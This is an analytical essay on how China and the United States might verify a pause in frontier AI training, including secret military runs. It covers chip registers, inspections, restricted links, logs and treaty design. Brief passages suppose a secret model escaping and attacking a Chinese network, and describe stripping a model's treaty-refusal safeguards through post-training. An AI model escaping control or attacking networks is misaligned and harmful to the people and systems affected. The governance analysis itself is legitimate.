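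Governments have good reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. One that finds nothing clears the suspect and may reveal how the accuser got its information, and the suspect can demand a visit in return. China was the target of a failed accusation in 1993, when the United States claimed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port with American experts present and found none. Washington refused to apologise, and Chinese officials still cite the case as evidence that American intelligence cannot be trusted.

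The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives no such right. A Chinese lawyer reading a pause agreement would therefore want to see the American implementing law as well.

China's own complaints about the Chemical Weapons Convention concern the chemical shells that Japanese troops left on its territory in the Second World War. In November 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *日遗化武问题是实现“无化武世界”目标的最大现实障碍* (2026) called them the greatest practical obstacle to a world free of chemical weapons. China accepts international inspectors at the sites where Japan is destroying the shells. This gives it useful practice in hosting inspectors, but the secrets at those sites are Japan's and 80 years old.

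### One warhead, many uses for a cluster

An inspector who finds an undeclared warhead has found a violation, because a warhead has only one use. But the same computing cluster can run a chatbot and then do work for an intelligence agency, and an inspector can't tell from the machines whether a job is permitted.

| What inspectors look at | Legitimate uses | Evidence of past use |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | None outside the arsenal | The warhead itself |
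| Enriched uranium | Reactor fuel, research | Missing weight, changed composition |
| Fermenter | Vaccines, beer | Traces of the organism, unless someone sterilised it |
| Chemical plant | Pesticides, plastics | Residues that can last for weeks or longer |
| AI chips | Almost any large computation | Logs, if the operator kept them and did not alter them |

Daley draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare weapons by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Missile silos are distinct and isolated, so satellites could count them. Biotechnology is neither, which helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Data centres fall in between, because observers can see the large ones but not what they are used for.

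This makes the biological precedent more relevant to hidden AI training than the nuclear one. After the laboratory stage, inspectors can still look for a germ weapon's storage, munitions and aircraft, but a trained model is a file that its owners can copy to other sites within hours, and discovering the training run afterwards does not undo the training.

Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's retaliation, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly might offer no such basis for restraint. China could accept the test ban in 1996 because its 45 tests had given it working warheads and a force that could retaliate. Nobody has identified a level of AI at which the country in second place could be equally confident that it had enough.

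## Assurances that could reduce Chinese suspicion

China could not rule out a small hidden US programme from outside, so it would have to decide how far American assurances made up for that. An assurance can make secret training less likely (p), slow it down (r), make it easier to detect (d), or shorten the time before China can respond (t). The letters are variables in the model of what China would lose from a pause. Their values are still guesses, but they allow a rough comparison between, say, a law against secret training and a shorter notice period. Washington could offer rules about who may train, inspections of declared sites, and insurance against whatever inspectors miss.

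### Rules about who may train

Writing the pause to bind the government as well as companies would probably help more than any other single step, and it needs no new technology. In the model, an open military exemption adds 15 points to the US lead over two years. If the pause covers government agencies but Beijing still sees a 30% chance that they will cheat, the expected addition falls to 4.5 points.

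The rule would have to cover training that agencies fund or contract out, as well as training on their own computers. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues forbid states to fund, host, supervise or procure banned research, and they give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A pause would need the same rule for training runs, because otherwise an agency could pay for one in a country that had not signed.

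No US official has proposed such a rule, and the Trump administration would probably resist it, since it demands "any lawful use" of AI for the armed forces. Chinese officials have not publicly asked for it either. In the post where it demanded proof that rules would bind American companies, Chinese state television also called on Washington to publish its rules and let third parties audit the companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States is already partway to meeting these demands, since an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The center also wants the administration to publish the secret framework under which it now vets new American models. Both steps would help show that companies had stopped training, but neither would cover an agency that trained models on its own computers.

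The Pentagon would be more likely to obey a pause that left its existing tools in service and let it adapt them. The limits in the draft treaty would allow this without a special military clause. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to new documents takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so an agency could do it more than 20 times before it needed approval. The limit would have to apply to a model's total post-training, because otherwise an agency could split one large run into many small ones.

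This allowance would reduce the temptation to cheat and keep any lawful military progress slow. China would have to accept that US forces could keep adapting models that started out more capable than its own, including for narrow tasks such as finding software flaws.

Each government would also have to declare its military chips. Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including its location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers and the links between them. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had watched them being destroyed, so an agency could not write off chips and then use them elsewhere.

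A register of military data centres would show a rival where a country keeps its military computing and how much it has. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a confidential annex to an arms treaty. But a rival could also use the register to choose targets, so military planners on both sides would object to handing it over.

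China could check the register against sales records, which it currently has no right to see. Scher and colleagues point out that even classified programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels, and they suggest that international inspectors examine samples of the sales data instead of all of it. If Chinese inspectors could pick a few hundred serial numbers from Nvidia's and AMD's records and ask to see those chips, hiding a large stock would become risky. If an agency had diverted 2% of the listed chips, a random sample of 200 would include at least one diverted chip about 98% of the time. The companies would have to reveal some customers, but nothing about the models those customers train. A sample would miss chips that never appeared in the records, such as those an agency had bought second-hand abroad.

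Congress could make a US promise harder for officials to break by forbidding agencies to spend money on any training run above the limit. In 1992, it similarly barred US nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign country tested first, which India did in 1998. Chinese officials could read the statute, and anyone who signed a secret contract for such a training run would be breaking the law.

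The record of funding bans is mixed, however. In the 1980s Congress cut off money for rebels in Nicaragua, and officials in the Reagan administration secretly raised it elsewhere. The Pentagon can also tell only a handful of senior members of Congress about its most sensitive programmes. A funding ban would probably make Beijing think US cheating is slightly less likely. If its estimate of that chance fell from 30% to 20%, the expected extra US lead would fall from 4.5 points to 3.

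A funding ban would reassure China more if people who saw violations could report them. Staff of US intelligence agencies can already take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to Congress, but not to a body that includes China. The draft treaty would go much further by cancelling confidentiality agreements that would stop a report, protecting contractors, suppliers and relatives, and offering asylum. Scher and colleagues left out cash rewards because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their own country.

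US counter-intelligence officers would object even if the channel offered no cash, since Chinese spies could use it to recruit Americans with access to secrets. A more acceptable version might send reports to an American inspector general, who would have to tell the treaty body of any credible complaint without passing on its contents. China would learn less and would be relying on an American official, but it would know which site to ask about.

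### Inspecting declared classified sites

Registers and laws still leave China relying on American paperwork, so its government would want to send inspectors. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, mainly to check that declared chips are not moved. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work at nuclear sites, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

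To count the chips at a classified site, inspectors would need access to the room but not to the data. The operator could limit what inspectors saw through managed access, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The count would show that the chips were there, but not what they were computing.

The simplest way to show that a cluster isn't secretly training a model is to switch its chips off and seal them, but this only suits a cluster that an agency does not need. For a cluster in use, Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the data links between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips keep fast links among themselves but can exchange only a little data with anything else. That is enough to send out a model's answers but too little for the updates that chips constantly share when they train a large model together. They think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment,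 and inspectors would never have to see any code.

A group of 128 H100s, working at 40% of peak speed, would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP and seven and a half months to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24. But it would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about 23 days, so restricted links would prevent frontier runs but not every forbidden run. Engineers are also finding ways to train across slow connections. The draft treaty bans research into such methods, but a classified team could ignore the ban.

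Inspectors could learn more from tamper-evident records, which are logs that reveal any alteration, for example because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. The operator would use them to account for every hour of chip time, and inspectors would check that the unexplained hours were too few for a forbidden run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator could not explain 5% of them, the missing time would be enough for about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the post-training limit but is well below 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 chips over the same period, the operator would have to explain almost 97% of the time to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

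A log can be false when it is first written, even if nobody alters it afterwards. To check it, inspectors would have to rerun some of the recorded jobs and compare the results in a data centre that both governments trusted to keep the material secret, and nobody has built one. An agency could hardly send a job that used intelligence reports to a building that Chinese officials had helped to secure, so this check would work for companies long before it worked for classified sites.

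The most intrusive check is the draft treaty's requirement that American and Chinese inspectors jointly approve training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The inspectors first confirm that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body may also order a pause if a model shows worrying abilities, and it may ask for copies of the model during and after training. Handing over a copy of a model trained on classified documents would reveal some of their contents, so a workable version would let inspectors test the model on site without taking a copy.

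Joint approval would let China and the United States veto each other's military training runs above the threshold. This would make cheating at declared sites very difficult, but an agency that wanted to cheat would use undeclared ones. Neither military is likely to accept a rival's veto for such a limited gain. Setting the threshold high enough to exclude routine model adaptation would reduce the conflict, because fewer runs would be subject to a veto.

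The next table shows roughly how close these methods are to use. The estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, Scher and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 and 2025, so some may be out of date.

| Method | Readiness | What it would show at a classified site |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, cameras, seals | Ready now | Declared chips are present and have not moved |
| Switching chips off under supervision | Ready now | Those chips are not training anything |
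| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Ready now, with uncertain results | Whether staff will report a breach |
| Restricted links between chips | Needs minor changes to equipment | Frontier runs are impractical on that cluster |
| Power, heat and network sensors | Needs research | Whether activity matches the declarations |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Needs research, perhaps under two years for one design | Which jobs the chips ran |
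| Running recorded jobs again | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Whether the logs are true |
| Security features inside chips | Needs two to five years of work | What each chip did |

After its dispute with Nvidia over the H20, Beijing would have little reason to believe what an American-designed chip reported about itself. Baker and colleagues write that on-chip checks have severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. They think separate devices that both governments have examined could be easier to secure and could work with existing chips.

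Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. As AI takes over more engineering, such refusals could partly replace human whistleblowers. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. But an agency that held a model's parameters might use post-training to remove the refusals.

### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

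The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, in Daley's summary, that arms control is rare because the transparency a government needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for one side and safe for the other. The problem is worst when governments cannot check compliance from outside and must enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on together, such as a classified data centre.

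Inspectors who checked a training run might also learn how quickly the host country could gather computing power in an emergency, which sites supported intelligence work and where the bottlenecks were. Even the limited information they needed for the treaty could help the inspectors' government plan an attack on the training site.

Better analysis software might ease this conflict by finding cheating with less data, but Daley argues that it can also make the conflict worse. Software that spots a forbidden run in records can also extract secrets from data that once looked harmless. For example, a series of reports on total chip use could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected country must also worry about what future software will find in data that its rival has stored.

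Better monitoring software can make a deal impossible. Suppose Beijing needs at least five kinds of record from a site and Washington can safely release seven, so a deal is possible. Better software then lets China judge compliance from four kinds of record, but it also lets China extract more secrets from each, so Washington will release only three and the two sides can no longer agree.

Politics can push the two sides further apart, as it did in the test-ban talks of 1963. Daley describes a cycle in which opponents point to each gap in the evidence and demand more access. These demands increase the fear of spying, so officials restrict access, which creates new gaps.

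This argument rests on logic and the history of nuclear talks, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. It is most convincing for detailed logs and sensors. Chip counts and sealed cabinets give sophisticated software much less to analyze, though they do reveal how much computing power a site has. This is a reason to start with simple checks at classified sites and reserve detailed ones for companies.

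To slow the cycle, Daley also proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have tested a way to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work against a government's intelligence service. Daley also wants experts from both countries to test methods together before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban, and he thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

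His argument assumes that both countries want warning of what the other is doing. He acknowledges that a country in the lead would have no reason to join if it expected a lasting, decisive advantage. The United States is in the lead, and several of its leaders say the winner will gain that kind of advantage, so it may have little interest in monitoring its own agencies even if the technology works.

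### A way out if the United States cheats

Inspections would leave some doubt, so China would want to limit the damage if its suspicions turned out to be right. One way is to shorten the notice it must give before leaving the treaty, from the 12 months in the draft to the four that Finke recommends. Two other researchers examined 86 international agreements and found that about 28% had notice periods shorter than four months.

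Finke based the four-month figure on a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to catch up. Four months gives the members time to respond by building a data centre. If no such country existed, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all, because countries have used these clauses controversially in other treaties. Finke did not have secret US training in mind, so applying the figure to Chinese suspicion is a new use of it, though the arithmetic is similar.

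A shorter notice period helps China only if China can detect a breach. With an 80% chance of detection, the shorter period reduces the expected extra US lead by 1.2 points. With a 30% chance, which is more realistic for a medium-sized programme on a military base, it reduces the lead by only about half a point.

But a short notice period would also let the United States leave quickly, and because it has more chips than China, it would gain more from a sudden return to full-speed training. The draft's 12-month notice period is meant to give other members time to ensure that a departing country cannot build dangerous AI. A Chinese government that left because Washington had cheated would therefore lose the large clusters it needed to catch up.

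A right to resume training after a proven breach would suit China better than a general right to leave. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty already allows the other party to suspend it. The draft AI treaty has different remedies. The injured country can demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection, which Washington could block. As a last resort, it can sabotage or attack the other side's AI hardware. China could therefore lawfully bomb an American data centre in some circumstances but not train a model to match the one inside. This follows from the draft's purpose, but it would make little sense to a government that mainly feared falling behind.

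It would be hard to agree on who decides that a breach has happened. If China alone could decide, it could invent a breach to resume training, and if a joint council had to agree, the United States could block the finding. A compromise might let the accuser resume training in steps, up to a declared amount of FLOP, while inspectors stayed in both countries. The accuser would stop again once the other side had opened the suspected site. This would protect China's position without ending the pause. Daley similarly wants graduated penalties, such as more inspections or the loss of market access, and a challenge process quick enough to act before the offender finishes and copies its model.

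Washington could also give China the power to stop US training. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each country shut down the other's large clusters, and chips that would need licences renewed by several governments. The US military would be very unlikely to put a switch controlled by China in a classified computer. Even if it did, the switches would work only on declared chips, and a hidden programme would use undeclared ones.

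### Starting in stages

A staged agreement would let each government see how the other behaved before it gave up anything important. Scher and colleagues outline one possible path as an illustration, not a recommendation. It starts with joint statements and limited declarations of hardware. The two governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including each system's purpose and the size and location of its data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Limits on training would come only after both sides had tested ways to verify compliance.

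The early warnings would do most to reduce Chinese suspicion if they covered military runs. If Washington declared a classified run that Chinese intelligence already knew about, it would earn some trust. If it left out such a run, Beijing would notice the omission before it had stopped its own work. Either way, China could later compare the declared runs with the register of chips. However, American agencies would have to reveal runs that were not yet prohibited.

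Staging a ban gives a government time to hide chips before the ban fully applies. To limit this, Scher and colleagues would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They expect it to take up to two years to bring the smallest covered clusters under monitoring, and an agency could secretly post-train a model on a cluster of that size. Long stages also give companies time to build better models, so a slow approach to a pause might leave the world with more dangerous models when the pause takes effect.

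### Easing chip controls

The United States could also compensate China for the risk of secret American training by loosening chip controls and selling it more advanced chips. This would not prevent such training, but it would make the pause more valuable to China. Suppose a pause that both sides honored was worth 5 points to Beijing and the relief from chip controls another 5. If Beijing could not detect cheating, it would then sign as long as it put the chance of American cheating below about 57%, compared with 29% without the relief. This assumes that China would receive the chips whether or not the United States cheated, so they would have to be delivered early.

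The draft treaty already includes some relief from export limits. Sales of AI chips between members are normally approved, and monitors track the chips to declared sites, but both the United States and China must agree to sales of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas a country that built its own factories and then withdrew could make chips for many years. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that if inspectors could confirm how buyers used their chips, Washington could stop banning sales to whole countries and still meet the bans' security aims, and American companies could earn more.

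American opponents of relief from chip controls have strong arguments. Relief would weaken the US bargaining position, because Washington could tighten the controls again if Beijing misbehaved but could not recall chips that had already arrived in China. It would also help the PLA, which uses commercial models, because a pause would not limit inference. Running more copies of existing models would be the main way to gain from AI during a pause, and with more chips the PLA could do this to search for software flaws or sort intelligence.

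More chips would also help China if the pause collapsed. By the rule that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace of progress, twice as many chips would speed up Chinese research by about 40%. Chip controls may also make a pause easier to police. Scher and Thiergart note that keeping AI chips in few countries reduces the number of governments whose cooperation inspectors need. They add that international cooperation might not be needed, at least in the short term, if strong controls and security kept the frontier inside the United States. An American who believed this would see no reason to offer China concessions in return for a pause.

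Conditions could meet some of these objections. Washington could release chips in batches, each only after the register and the inspectors' counts had matched for another 90 days. It could require restricted links, so that buyers could use the chips for inference but not for frontier training, or place the chips in a third country that would disconnect them after a breach. None of this would stop Beijing from letting the PLA use the chips for permitted inference. Relief in small batches is still a plausible bargaining term, but relief for chipmaking machines is not. The chip rules of November 2026 moved US policy away from relief.

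### What the 2026 agreements add

The two governments could use the incident channel they announced in September 2026 to ask about suspicious sites. This would shorten response times if both sides agreed to answer within days, as the draft treaty requires. The channel does not directly address secret training, because an agency training a model in secret would not report it.

If a secret US model escaped and attacked a Chinese network, Washington would have to disclose the model through the channel or hide the cause of the incident. That choice might deter a cautious official from starting a secret programme, but only if the rules covered incidents involving classified systems.

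The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions has even less to do with training. An agency could train a model in secret and still comply fully by giving a commander the final decision on each strike. Secret training also would not violate the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

Their value is that officials have started to discuss military AI at all. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the 2024 agreement as the most significant result of otherwise modest talks and propose building on it with an official dialogue on military uses of AI. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons and runs a centre for cooperative monitoring. They suggest that the centre help bring more technical experts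 into unofficial talks with China. These experts could begin the joint tests that Daley wants without committing either government to a pause.

### Ranking the assurances

This ranking is based on how much each assurance would reduce China's risk and how soon the two governments could adopt it, and it reflects judgement more than measurement. The figures come from the same model and, except in the first row, are based on the assumption that the pause already covers the agencies.

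| Rank | Assurance | What it changes | Likely effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rule that covers agencies and contractors | Chance of training | Expected extra US lead falls from 15 points to 4.5 | Both militaries would have to accept limits |
| 2 | Register of military chips, with counts and samples of sales records | Speed and chance of detection | Down to 1.8 points if a hidden programme could reach only a fifth of the normal pace | Reveals military capacity |
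| 3 | Sealed chips or restricted links at classified sites | Speed | Prevents frontier runs on declared military chips | Access for foreign inspectors |
| 4 | Right to resume, or short notice | Time to respond | Large if detection is likely, small otherwise | Disputes over what counts as a breach |
| 5 | Funding ban and whistleblower protection | Chance of training and of detection | Down to 3 points if suspicion fell from 30% to 20% | Limited oversight of secret programmes |
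| 6 | Joint approval of military runs | Chance of training at declared sites | Little effect on hidden sites | A rival's veto |
| 7 | Relief from chip controls | Value of the pause to China | No effect on secret training | Loses US leverage and helps the PLA |
| 8 | Detailed monitoring of what classified chips compute | Chance of detection | Possibly large, but years away | Unfinished technology and fear of spying |

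The second row assumes that a hidden programme could not draw on the declared chips. Chips missing from the register might sustain a fifth of the normal pace, but could hardly sustain half. If China valued the pause at 5 points and there were no detection, Beijing would then refuse to sign only if it put the chance of cheating above about 71%, compared with 29% if a hidden programme could run at half pace.

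### What China would have to open

Washington would ask for the same assurances, and some of them would be harder for Beijing to give. A rule on state training would have to cover the PLA's institutes, the state-owned arms makers and the seven defence universities. China would have to register supercomputers at military institutions such as the National University of Defense Technology and let foreign inspectors count the chips inside.

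A Chinese law against secret training would reassure Americans less than an American law might reassure Beijing, because the Chinese law would bind officials only while the Communist Party's leadership wanted it to. Interviews would have a similar problem, because the draft treaty lets a researcher's own government supervise them, and few Chinese engineers would admit to a secret project with an official in the room. American negotiators would therefore probably want more physical access in China than they offered at home, and Chinese negotiators would call that unfair.

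Smuggled chips would be especially awkward to register. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Owners who registered these chips would be admitting that they had evaded American rules, but any cluster left undeclared would breach the treaty. An amnesty for chips registered before a deadline would solve much of this problem, although American officials would have to accept that the smuggling had succeeded.

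Transparency and security conflict most sharply at China's chip factories. American sales records do not cover the chips made there, so inspectors would have to track them from the production line. But if American inspectors learned how many working chips each factory produced and where production was failing, Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls.

A third party could do the counting in the factories and report only the totals, while China could sample American sales records directly. Each government would then be offering the information that the other finds hardest to get from outside. Beijing would still have to trust that the totals alone would not help the Commerce Department, and it would be more likely to do so if Washington had promised not to add new controls during the pause.
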